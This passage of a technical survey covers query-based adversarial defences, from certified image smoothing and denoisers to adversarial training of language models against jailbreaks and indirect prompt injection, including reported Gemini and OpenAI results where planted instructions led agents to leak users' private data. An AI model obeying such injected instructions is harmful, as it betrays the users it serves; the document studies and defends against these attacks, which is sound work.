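Here p_A is the probability of the most common answer, p_B is that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the defender can use the simpler bound R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

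An attack y of length r shifts the centre of the noise distribution. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary perpendicular to y, with every wrong answer on the far side. The attack then lowers the share of correct answers from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which reaches one half at r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose the defender sends 100,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.5 and gets the same answer every time. The true p_A could still be slightly below 1. Its lower bound at 99.9% confidence satisfies p^100,000 = 0.001, so p = 0.99993. Then Φ⁻¹(p) is 3.81 and the certified radius is 0.5 × 3.81 ≈ 1.9, more than seven times the 64/255 budget used in earlier sections. If only 99% of the answers agreed, the radius would be about 1.15.

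The number of copies limits the radius even when every answer agrees. With σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius is 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.23 for 1,000 and 1.60 for 10,000. At the GPT-6 Luna rate used earlier, certifying one image with 100,000 queries would cost about $10, so certifying 10,000 test images would cost about $100,000.

The certificate needs only labels, so it works with interfaces that return no probabilities. It also holds when the hosted model samples randomly, provided the sampling is independent of the added noise and the model does not change during the measurement. The defender must add the noise first. Denoising, rounding and compression can follow, because the proof treats everything after the noise as part of the classifier.

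### Adding a denoiser

Ordinary classifiers perform poorly on noisy images, so smoothing them directly certifies few images. When Salman and colleagues did this with a standard ResNet-110, they certified only 3% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.5. Their alternative, denoised smoothing, passes each noisy image through a trained denoiser before the fixed model classifies it.

If D_x is a denoiser with weights x, a is a clean image and δ is the noise, the training loss that Zhang and colleagues use is the average over images and noise of

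‖D_x(a + δ) − a‖² + γ · CE(f(D_x(a + δ)), f(a)).

In this formula, f is the fixed model and γ sets the weight of the second term. The first term measures how well the denoiser restores the picture, which requires no queries. The second, the stability loss, is the cross-entropy between the model's answers on the denoised and clean pictures. It requires no human labels, but it trains the denoiser to preserve the model's mistakes.

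The stability loss matters because a denoised picture can look good and still be hard to classify. Salman and colleagues found that denoisers trained with this loss left strange artefacts but gave higher certified accuracy than denoisers trained only to restore pictures.

### How ZO-AE-DS uses queries

Only the stability loss needs a gradient from the fixed model. If z is the front end's output and L is the stability loss, the chain rule gives

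∇ₓL = (∂z/∂x)ᵀ ∇_zL.

Software computes the first factor exactly and estimates the second from queries. For example, suppose z has two values, which change by 2 and −1 when one weight increases by 1. If the estimated slopes of the loss with respect to those values are 0.3 and 0.5, the estimated slope for that weight is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1.

The defender doesn't need to store the large matrix ∂z/∂x. Zhang and colleagues hold the estimated slopes fixed, multiply them by the corresponding entries of z, add the products and differentiate the sum with respect to x. The differentiation takes one ordinary backward pass through the front end.

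Zhang and colleagues' method, ZO-AE-DS, uses an autoencoder to shrink z. For CIFAR-10, an encoder compresses the denoised picture's 3,072 values to 192, and a decoder turns those 192 values back into a picture for the fixed model. The defender treats the decoder and the model as a single black box, so it can measure all 192 slopes with 193 queries.

Training has two stages:

1. The defender trains the encoder and decoder to reproduce clean images. This stage uses ordinary gradients and no queries.
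2. The defender freezes the decoder and trains the denoiser and encoder together on the full loss, using queries for the stability term.

Updating the decoder in the second stage would require slopes for all 3,072 of its output values, which the compression is meant to avoid. Zhang and colleagues also tried pretraining the denoiser, but this lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 35.50% to 26.26%. They suggest that the pretrained denoiser got stuck in a poor local optimum.

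### What the compression gained

The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. All the query-based methods use 192 directions, and the last three columns give certified accuracy at each radius.

| Method | Gradients | Clean accuracy | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained on noisy images | True | 76.44% | 60.64% | 41.19% | 21.11% |
| Denoiser | True | 71.80% | 51.74% | 30.22% | 11.87% |
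| Denoiser and autoencoder | True | 75.97% | 59.12% | 38.50% | 18.18% |
| Denoiser | Random directions | 44.81% | 19.16% | 5.06% | 0.30% |
| ZO-AE-DS | Random directions | 63.13% | 45.69% | 27.84% | 10.89% |
| ZO-AE-DS | All coordinates | 72.23% | 54.87% | 35.50% | 16.37% |

ZO-AE-DS did better than the denoiser trained with true gradients only because it had an autoencoder. Training the same architecture with true gradients gave 38.50% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, three percentage points more than training it with estimated gradients. Most of the improvement over direct query-based training came from the compression, which raised certified accuracy from 5.06% to 27.84% even with random directions, and the rest came from measuring every coordinate.

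The noise level in these experiments is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues state a variance of 0.25, which means σ = 0.5. But their clean accuracy for the retrained classifier is close to the 77% that Salman and colleagues list for the same method at small radii, where low noise works best, so the results look more like σ = 0.25. At that noise level, the certified radius can't exceed 0.95, even with 100,000 identical answers.

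Compression is harder for larger images. In the next table, each pair gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Restricted ImageNet is a ten-class subset with full-size images.

| Dataset and compression | Denoiser, true gradients | With autoencoder, true gradients | ZO-AE-DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16:1 | 71.80%, 30.22% | 75.97%, 38.50% | 72.23%, 35.50% |
| STL-10, 48:1 | 53.36%, 21.61% | 54.26%, 34.85% | 45.67%, 26.70% |
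| Restricted ImageNet, 130:1 | 89.33%, 68.87% | 71.07%, 53.60% | 63.60%, 43.13% |

On STL-10, whose pictures are 96 by 96 pixels, the autoencoder still helped, but accuracy at radius 0.5 was eight points lower with estimated gradients than with true ones. The defence also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 31 points from the unprotected ResNet-18's 76.6%. On Restricted ImageNet, the autoencoder itself caused most of the loss in clean accuracy, which fell by 18 points with true gradients and by another 7 with estimated ones.

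The method also works on models that don't classify. Zhang and colleagues protected a network that reconstructs handwritten digits from partial measurements. Under attacks of length 2, its error fell from 0.493 to 0.217, while its error without an attack rose from 0.112 to 0.141.

### Counting the training queries

Zhang and colleagues don't report a total number of queries, but their settings allow an estimate. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, the forward differences take 193 queries per image, and training from scratch lasts 600 epochs, or passes through the data. With one noisy copy of each image per epoch, the total is

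50,000 × 193 × 600 ≈ 5.8 billion queries.

Querying the clean images for their target answers adds only 50,000 queries, because the defender can store the results. At the Luna rate, the run would cost about $580,000, and at 10,000 queries per minute it would take 13 months. Zhang and colleagues could query their black-box model much faster than a hosted one because it ran on their own graphics card. An epoch took about 29 minutes, so 600 epochs would take 12 days.

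Training with fewer queries gave weaker defences. With the autoencoder and 20 random directions, training takes about 630 million queries and reached 17.85% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Halving the compressed size to 96 values looks more promising, since it would roughly halve the number of queries and, with true gradients, lowered certified accuracy only from 38.50% to 37.09%. Zhang and colleagues did not test this smaller size with estimated gradients.

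For Restricted ImageNet, the same number of epochs would take about 27 billion queries, because each of the 38,472 training images needs 1,153.

### A better denoiser

*Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2023) changed the denoiser and the loss. The denoiser is a UNet, which shrinks a picture in stages and then enlarges it, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the first half to the second. It predicts a correction and adds it to the noisy picture. ZO-RUDS trains this denoiser without an autoencoder and estimates the gradient from random directions, while ZO-AE-RUDS adds an autoencoder and estimates the gradient along every coordinate.

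On CIFAR-10, ZO-RUDS reached 77.89% clean accuracy and 38.31% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. ZO-AE-RUDS reached 79.87% and 42.90%, compared with 70.90% and 33.21% for ZO-AE-DS when Verma and colleagues reran it. The gap was larger on STL-10, where certified accuracy rose from 26.10% to 47.31%.

Much of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from two terms that Verma and colleagues added to the loss. One measures the similarity between the model's outputs on clean and denoised images, and the other measures the difference between the two sets of outputs as a whole. Without these terms, ZO-AE-RUDS reached 36.01% at radius 0.5. The printed objective adds the similarity term to a loss that the defender minimises, which would push the outputs apart, so its sign is worth checking when reproducing the method.

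Some of the results are hard to explain. At radius 0.75, ZO-AE-RUDS certified 30.23% of images when trained with 20 queries per gradient estimate but 23.21% with 192, although more queries should give a better estimate. The noise level is also inconsistent. The text gives a variance of 0.25, which means σ = 0.5, but one table of similar results is labelled σ = 0.25, and another table for σ = 0.5 shows lower accuracy. The method needs independent replication before a defender pays for a long training run.

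ZO-AE-RUDS also uses more queries than ZO-AE-DS. Its central differences take 384 queries per image, so 600 epochs on CIFAR-10 take about 11.5 billion.

### Adding an attacker to the training

All of these methods minimise an average loss under random noise, not a worst-case loss. The guarantee comes from the certificate, which the defender computes after training.

Average training still helps against worst-case attacks because the radius depends on p_A. At σ = 0.25, raising p_A from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the radius from 0.32 to 0.58. But training on noise alone doesn't target the directions in which an attacker could most easily change the answer.

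A true minimax version would place a maximum inside the average over images:

min over x of E_a [ max over ‖y‖ ≤ ρ of E_δ CE(f(D_x(a + y + δ)), c) ].

The attacker chooses y for each image before the noise is drawn, so a good attack has to work for most noise samples. SmoothAdv, a 2019 method, trains a whole classifier this way with true gradients. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that SmoothAdv certifies 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, compared with 43.0% for training with noise alone. A front end might gain less, since the classifier behind it stays fixed.

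With ZO-AE-DS, each attack step would need another 193 queries per image. Ten attack steps and one defence step would take 2,123 queries per image, for a total of about 64 billion queries over 600 epochs. At the earlier rates, this would cost $6.4 million and take 12 years. Averaging each gradient over four noise samples would quadruple the cost and time.

A version that needs fewer queries would update both players from the same point, as ZO-GDA does, using one batch of queries for both. The defender would store each image's perturbation and improve it once per epoch. The total would stay at 5.8 billion queries, but the front end would change many times between epochs, leaving each stored perturbation out of date. This may be the most practical way to test minimax training on a front end, though neither Zhang and colleagues nor Verma and colleagues tried it.

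In either version, the noise also smooths the loss that the attacker climbs, but the smoothed loss can still have several peaks.

### Training on substitute models

Salman and colleagues avoid querying the fixed model during training by using surrogates, which are models the defender owns and can differentiate. The defender trains a denoiser to stabilise the surrogates' answers, then places it in front of the fixed model.

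For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the surrogate approach worked almost as well as having the real gradients. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 31% with a surrogate and 33% with full access. The surrogates were smaller networks of the same family, which probably helped. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 20% with the surrogate approach and 41% with full access, even though the defender could use 14 surrogates.

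Salman and colleagues tested the same approach on commercial services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. They certified 100 ImageNet pictures on each, using 100 noisy copies per picture, or 10,000 queries per service. Denoisers raised certified accuracy on all four, and those trained on surrogates generally did best. With only 100 copies per picture and σ = 0.25, no certified radius could exceed 0.375 at 99.9% confidence.

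### Copying the model

In distillation, the defender queries the fixed model and trains a copy to give the same outputs. *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents DUCD, which makes such a copy and then applies randomised smoothing to it. On CIFAR-10, 20 million queries produced a copy with 93.01% accuracy, compared with 93.15% for the original ResNet-34. When the queries used CIFAR-10.1, which has a slightly different distribution, the copy reached 89.07%.

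With 20 million queries each, DUCD had a reported certified accuracy of 64.28% at radius 0.5, and ZO-AE-DS had 12.65%. This comparison is unfair to ZO-AE-DS because 20 million queries are enough for only about two of its 600 epochs.

The certified results are doubtful. The paper reports 64.54% certified accuracy against attacks that can change every pixel value by up to 0.5. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, such an attack can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. Every certified picture would then need the same label as the grey one, so with ten equally common classes, certified accuracy could be at most about 10%. The paper's figure for ordinary randomised smoothing, 65.20% at radius 0.5, is also more than 20 points above the values reported by Zhang et al. and Carlini et al. The evidence that a copy can match the original's accuracy is more convincing than the evidence for its robustness.

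If the defender copies the hosted model, the certificate applies only to the copy, so the defender has to deploy the copy instead. Later certificates then need no queries to the hosted model, but the copy won't benefit from the provider's updates, and the provider's terms may forbid copying.

### Using a ready-made diffusion model

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise step by step, so it is already trained to denoise. Carlini and colleagues put an existing diffusion model in front of an existing classifier without further training.

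The defender only has to match the noise levels. A diffusion model takes as input a picture scaled by √α plus noise of variance 1 − α, so the defender chooses the step at which (1 − α)/α = σ² and multiplies the noisy picture by √α. These models usually represent colours on a scale from −1 to 1, so σ = 0.5 on the usual 0-to-1 scale becomes σ = 1.0, which gives α = 0.5 and a multiplier of about 0.71.

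With a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, this approach reached 83.8% clean accuracy and 55.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. On ImageNet, with a larger classifier, it reached 71.1% certified accuracy at the same radius. It used no training queries and did 20 points better on CIFAR-10 than ZO-AE-DS, which used billions. The comparison isn't exact because ZO-AE-DS used a different classifier, a ResNet-110.

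Part of the advantage comes from training on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models and measured a fixed classifier's accuracy on the denoised images. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a diffusion model trained only at that noise level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range. A defender training a denoiser for ZO-AE-DS could also vary the noise, at least in the restoration term, without using more queries.

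One denoising step is usually enough. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the full iterative process takes a number of steps proportional to the starting noise level. The full process can also invent details that change the picture's class. However, Carlini and colleagues found a deterministic multi-step sampler that raised the Wide-ResNet's accuracy on denoised pictures from 64.0% to 73.0% at σ = 0.5. It ran the diffusion model 35 times per picture, but on the defender's own hardware, so the number of queries stayed the same.

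Denoising with a diffusion model works less well at high noise. On ImageNet at radius 3, it was several points behind classifiers trained for smoothing. It also needs a model trained on similar images, which may not exist for specialised data such as medical scans.

### Purifying inputs without a certificate

Sending thousands of noisy copies for every customer request is impractical for a busy service. Purification defences instead clean each input once or a few times, but they give up the formal guarantee.

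Randomness is important for these defences because, if the purifier always cleans a picture in the same way, the attacker can treat the purifier and the model as one function and search it through queries as before. *PuriDefense* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides each picture into patches and cleans each patch with a purifier chosen at random from a pool. The defender trains the purifiers to undo attacks on unprotected models, and so can use substitute models instead of querying the fixed model.

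PuriDefense was tested on CIFAR-10 against Square, an attack that searches by changing random square patches of the image. After 2,500 queries per image, accuracy was 0.9% without a defence, 2.1% with a single deterministic purifier and 67.8% with PuriDefense. Clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 84.1%. These results cover only short attacks, and an attacker with more queries could average repeated answers to remove some of the defence's randomness.

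Diffusion models can also purify inputs by adding noise and then removing it. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Purify++*, found that the amount of randomness in the removal step affects accuracy under attack. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 90.51% with a deterministic step, 92.98% with a fully random one and 93.36% with a partly random one.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the training queries and CIFAR-10 results. The classifiers and test conditions differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

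| Method | Training queries | Certified accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Own classifier trained on noisy images | 0 | 41.19% |
| Denoiser trained on surrogates | 0 | 20% |
| Ready-made diffusion denoiser | 0 | 55.7% |
| DUCD | 20 million | 64.28%, but doubtful |
| ZO-AE-DS | 5.8 billion | 35.50% |
| ZO-AE-RUDS | 11.5 billion | 42.90% |
| PuriDefense | 0 | No certificate |

For ordinary photographs, a ready-made diffusion denoiser is the best starting point because it needs no training queries and works with an interface that returns only labels. ZO-AE-DS needs probabilities precise enough to show the effect of a 0.005 step in the compressed values. Many interfaces no longer provide such probabilities.

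A defender with plenty of labelled data should also consider training a separate classifier on noisy images, which requires no queries to the fixed model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this gave higher certified accuracy than ZO-AE-DS. A front end is worthwhile mainly when the fixed model has abilities that the defender can't reproduce.

If no suitable diffusion model exists, the defender can use surrogates or distillation. Surrogates are preferable when similar models are available and training queries are expensive. Distillation suits a defender who expects to issue many certificates and has permission to copy the model. It takes 20 million queries, which would be enough to certify only 200 images on the hosted model at 100,000 queries per image.

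ZO-AE-DS and its successors make sense in a narrower case, when the data is unusual, no similar model is available, and queries are nearly free. A sealed model that a vendor installed on the defender's own machines might meet all three conditions, if it returns precise probabilities. For a high-volume service that can make only one query per request, random purification is more realistic, but the defender must then rely on attack tests instead of a certificate.

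## Training language models against query-based attacks

Someone attacking a language model writes text instead of making small changes to an image. In a *jailbreak*, a user words a request so that the model gives an answer its rules forbid. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the model later reads while working for a user. A model that can send email may then forward that user's private data to the attacker.

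### From small steps to search

The attacker's variable y is now a string of tokens. If V is the vocabulary and n is the number of tokens the attacker may write, the problem becomes

min over x of max over y ∈ Vⁿ of f(x, y).

The smallest possible change to y is to replace one token with another, so the smoothing step μ cannot shrink towards zero and the loss has no gradient in y to estimate. Trying every string is also impossible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 20.

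One substitute is search, in which the attacker edits a string, queries the model and keeps the edits that raise the loss. Another is to sample many strings from a language model and keep the best. The most powerful is to train a language model to write attacks. If its weights are φ and it writes string y with probability π_φ(y), its trainer maximises the average loss, whose gradient is

∇_φ E[f(x, y)] = E[(f(x, y) − b) ∇_φ log π_φ(y)],

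where b is any constant. The trainer computes ∇_φ log π_φ in the ordinary way because the attacking model is its own, so only f needs queries. This policy gradient is a standard tool of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. Suppose the attacker picks between two phrasings with equal probability, and they succeed 80% and 20% of the time. The gradient with respect to the log-odds of the first phrasing is 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.15, so training shifts the attacker towards it.

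An attack often either succeeds or fails outright, so failed attempts give a search little information about how to improve. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, counted an attack on Google's Gemini as successful only if the model called a specific function with the user's private data in it. They first used another model to grade near misses, but it ranked them poorly. So for one attack they used edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the model's response into the call the attacker wants.

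### What survives of the theory

A finite set of strings always contains a worst one, so the worst-case loss g(x) still exists. Danskin's theorem still holds. But strong concavity, the condition number κ and the query bounds in d_y no longer apply. The argument for a slow defender also fails, because a tiny change in x can make a completely different string the worst.

The defender's half of the theory fares better. If f is smooth in x with constant ℓ for every string, g is weakly convex, and the Moreau envelope introduced for concave problems still measures progress. Suppose each attack falls short of the worst loss by at most δ, and the defender's gradients have length at most L. After T descent steps of size α, the average squared gradient of the envelope is at most

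2Δ/(αT) + 4ℓδ + 2αℓL²,

where Δ is how far the envelope starts above its minimum. If α shrinks as 1/√T, the first and last terms vanish, and bringing their sum down to ε² takes order ε⁻⁴ rounds. The middle term remains. With ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the gradient's length levels off at √0.4, or about 0.63, however long training lasts. Only a better attacker lowers that floor, and no one can verify δ without ruling out every other string.

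### How model owners run the loop

A model's owner searches for harmful or hijacking inputs by querying the current model, adds them to the training data, updates the weights with ordinary gradients, and then repeats the search on the updated model. Only the search has to work without gradients.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5-Mini to follow an instruction hierarchy that ranks system instructions first, followed by those from the developer, the user and external tools. Each task contains a high-priority rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a blank space for a lower-priority message. An attacking model without safety training proposes a message, is told whether the current GPT-5-Mini breaks the rule, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. GPT-5-Mini then answers the final message several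 times, and a policy-gradient step rewards the answers that kept the rule.

The attacking model's weights never change, but its attacks get harder to resist because it tests them against an improving defender. A short Python program grades each answer, so the defender has less opportunity to earn reward by fooling a judge. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, so a model that refuses everything scores badly.

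| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness against people who adapt their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour with a safety policy in the prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Accuracy on hard science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The second row is the most informative because people can try attacks that the attacking model never used. Their success rate fell by two thirds, from 36.2% to 11.8%. The last two rows show slightly worse performance in ordinary conversation.

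Owners can also avoid discrete search by perturbing the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, where gradients exist. The worst vectors usually correspond to no real text, but finding them is much cheaper. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, add a method called WARDEN, which gives the hardest examples more weight. The core of its objective replaces the average loss with

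s · log(average of exp(loss/s)).

For losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2, while this formula gives 3.67 at s = 1 and approaches 5 as s shrinks. At s = 1, the hardest example receives 95% of the weight in the gradient.

Adding WARDEN to one existing method cut the average success rate of four types of attack on Mistral-7B, an open model, from 44.1% to 20.6%. Adding it to another method cut the rate from 10.0% to about 5.7%. On Llama-3-8B, one version blocked every attack but answered only 65% of harmless queries properly. The tests used 40 harmful requests, so each request changes the success rate of an attack type by 2.5 percentage points.

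### Results from Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the most detailed before-and-after figures. They generated varied conversations containing invented private data, used automated attacks to find successful injections, and had a model rewrite those into thousands more. For each, they produced a safe response by adding a warning to the prompt, and kept only responses that carried out the user's original request. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs and also applied reinforcement learning.

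The next table compares it with an undefended Gemini 2.0. Each figure is the share of held-out conversations in which the best injection extracted a passport number. The attacks were new and optimised against each model separately.

| Task and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, branching search by a language model | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, attacker model with a critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
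| Email, random-token search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, branching search by a language model | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, attacker model with a critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, random-token search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, by which they mean percentage points, since the average fell from 89% to 42%. Random tokens nearly stopped working, but fluent text often still worked. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function, so the 94.6% suggests that resistance to fluent attacks carried over poorly to an unfamiliar tool. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

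Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust when tested with old attacks. A fixed set of 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. An owner who stops after one round and retests with the same attacks would therefore overestimate the benefit.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the company's browser agent. The attacker tries each injection in a simulator and reads the agent's actions and private reasoning before revising the injection, which gives it an advantage over outside attackers. OpenAI then retrained the agent on the attacks that worked and released the new version to all users, but published no before-and-after figures.

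Its successor, GPT-Red, trains alongside a collection of defending models, so both sides improve together. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, trained with GPT-Red's attacks, failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections. The models came out four months apart, so other changes may explain part of the gain. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol and attributes this to new training techniques.

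### Defensive prompts

A defender who can't change the model's weights can still add instructions to its prompt. The attacker and defender then both have to search for text that works. The defender can collect a pool of attacks, measure several candidate prompts against it, keep the prompt with the lowest failure rate, and look for new attacks on that prompt. Testing 20 candidates against 200 attacks with five answers each takes 20,000 queries, or about $2 on GPT-6 Luna at the rate used earlier. The chosen prompt's low failure rate is partly luck, so the defender should measure it again on attacks that weren't used to choose it. The test should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a prompt that makes the model refuse everything would score best.

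In the calendar task, Shi and colleagues added a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. The strongest attack, optimised with the warning in place, succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0, down from 100%. On the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5, the same warning reduced success from 94.6% to 6.2%. In this task, the warning did more than adversarial training. But it also forbids the model from sharing information that a user may want shared, such as a passport number with a travel agent. A description of prompt injection with examples, placed before the untrusted text, did little to reduce attack success.

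Attackers with full access can defeat such prompts. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested three defensive prompts, including one produced by optimisation, on three open models. Under its strongest attack, the models refused at most 2% of 50 harmful requests. This attack used the model's loss values and worked better without gradients than with them, so hiding gradients alone offers little protection. An attacker who sees only text has a harder task, but these results don't measure how much harder.

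### Input filters

A filter reads incoming text and blocks what looks like an attack. It is easier to train than the image front ends in the previous section because it passes or blocks the text without altering it. Let p_x(y) be the probability that a filter with weights x lets string y through, and let h(y) be 1 if the hosted model would obey the attack and 0 otherwise. The loss is

f(x, y) = p_x(y) · h(y), so ∇ₓf = h(y) ∇ₓp_x(y).

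The hosted model affects only h(y), which does not depend on the filter. The defender can therefore label each text with one query, or several if the model's behaviour varies, and then train the filter with exact gradients. Labelling 100,000 texts with one query each costs about $10 on Luna at the earlier rate. The training objective also needs a penalty for blocking harmless text. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a service that processes a million harmless documents a day would block 10,000 of them.

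Simple filters are a weak defense. Shi and colleagues tested one that blocks text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, because fluent instructions don't have high perplexity. Chen and colleagues' attack reduced the robustness of a perplexity filter to 0% on all three models.

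Training a filter on attacks may protect it only against similar attacks. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied models that score text for search engines and for reinforcement learning. Training against one type of attack often failed to protect against others, while combining several types worked better. They did not test safety filters, but these also score text and could have the same weakness. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and retrained parts of its own classifiers after the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many requests.

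Randomised smoothing gives filters a small guarantee. The defender replaces random tokens in many copies of the text and averages the filter's verdicts. For a safety detector built on GPT-4o, Chen and colleagues certified an average radius of 2.02 tokens, meaning that, on average, changing about two tokens cannot make the smoothed detector miss a harmful request. An injected instruction is usually much longer. Randomised defences also retained 62% to 88% robustness against their attacks, but Chen and colleagues attribute much of this to randomness disrupting the search rather than to real resistance.

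### Fine-tuning services

A customer of a fine-tuning service can use much the same method as Google DeepMind by uploading attacks paired with safe answers. Each round is a full training job, so the customer can run only a handful, too few for the guarantee, which requires on the order of ε⁻⁴ rounds.

The laboratories' results are encouraging but don't transfer directly to customers, who often control only the training examples. Shi and colleagues combined supervised examples with reinforcement learning, and Guo and colleagues mixed in other tasks to preserve the model's abilities. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the training data is harmless, according to earlier research cited in *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A customer should therefore include ordinary requests in the data and compare the tuned model with the original on attacks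 outside the training topic. OpenAI is also winding down its fine-tuning service.

### Training weights without backpropagation

Researchers also use gradient estimates to save memory when training language models whose weights they have. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients, has to store intermediate results from every layer, while a finite difference only requires running the model twice.

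*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced MeZO, the best-known method. MeZO shifts all the weights along one random Gaussian direction, measures the loss, then shifts them the opposite way and measures again. The central difference gives the slope, and MeZO moves the weights along the direction in proportion to it. It doesn't store the direction because it can regenerate it from the random seed.

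MeZO needs no more memory than running the model. On a single 80 GB graphics card, it could train a model with 30 billion parameters, compared with 2.7 billion for ordinary fine-tuning. With a 13-billion-parameter model, it matched or came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning on 7 of 11 tasks, though it took 20,000 steps instead of 625. It can also train on accuracy, which has no useful gradient. Models trained this way reached 92.7% on a sentiment task, compared with 93.3% using the usual loss, and 68.6% on classifying questions, compared with 94.3%.

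These results are surprising because d_x is in the billions, and the standard analysis makes the step size about d_x times smaller. The explanation lies in the curvature. Let v be the gradient and H a matrix that bounds the curvature, with largest value ℓ. For a Gaussian direction u and a very small μ, the estimate is (u·v)u, and the expected change in the loss after a step of size α is at most

−α‖v‖² + (α²/2)(‖v‖² tr H + 2vᵀHv).

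Here tr H is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The *effective rank* r is tr H divided by ℓ, so the bracket is at most (r + 2)ℓ‖v‖², and any α below 2/((r + 2)ℓ) lowers the loss on average. If every direction has the same curvature, r equals d_x. But if one direction has curvature 1 and 999 others have curvature 0.001, r is only about 2, and the largest safe step is about 250 times as long as it would be if r were d_x.

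Malladi and colleagues did not measure r for a large model, which would take too much computation. They cite evidence that fine-tuning can work while adjusting fewer than 200 combinations of the weights. MeZO worked only when a prompt made the new task resemble the model's original training, which also fits the explanation.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) offer a second one in *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization*. Training on one example changes the model's output on another by an amount that depends on the inner product of two gradients. Projecting the gradients onto random directions preserves this inner product with an error that depends mainly on the number of directions. In their analysis, the error grows with the size of the model's output, not with the number of weights.

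Newer methods exploit the low rank directly. In *Powering Up Zeroth-Order Training via Subspace Gradient Orthogonalization*, Lang, Wang and colleagues (2026) probe each weight matrix only within a small random subspace and even out the strengths of the directions in the gradient estimate. Their method matched MeZO's accuracy on a sentiment task with 24.7% of the queries. In *Zeroth-Order Riemannian Optimization on Fixed-Rank Manifolds for LLM Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) restrict the whole update to a fixed low rank and prove convergence for nonconvex losses.

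None of this helps an outsider, who can't run a hosted model with shifted weights. These problems also have no opponent. An owner short of memory could use MeZO for the defender's step in adversarial training, but the attacker would still have to search for text.

### Zeroth-order steps and resistance to tampering

Because gradient estimates use the loss at shifted weights, they might steer a model towards weights that tolerate small disturbances. In *Aligned but Fragile*, from May 2026, Liu and colleagues tested this on safety training. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 ordinary gradient steps on safety data, then ten zeroth-order steps that changed either all layers or only the four that seemed most sensitive. They then rounded the model's numbers to four bits or added random noise, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests from the standard HarmBench collection.

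| Disturbance | Original | After 100 gradient steps | Ten more steps, all layers | Ten more steps, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Four-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Four-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 12.3% |
| Strong noise in the weights | 16.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Noise in the activations | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 19.9% |

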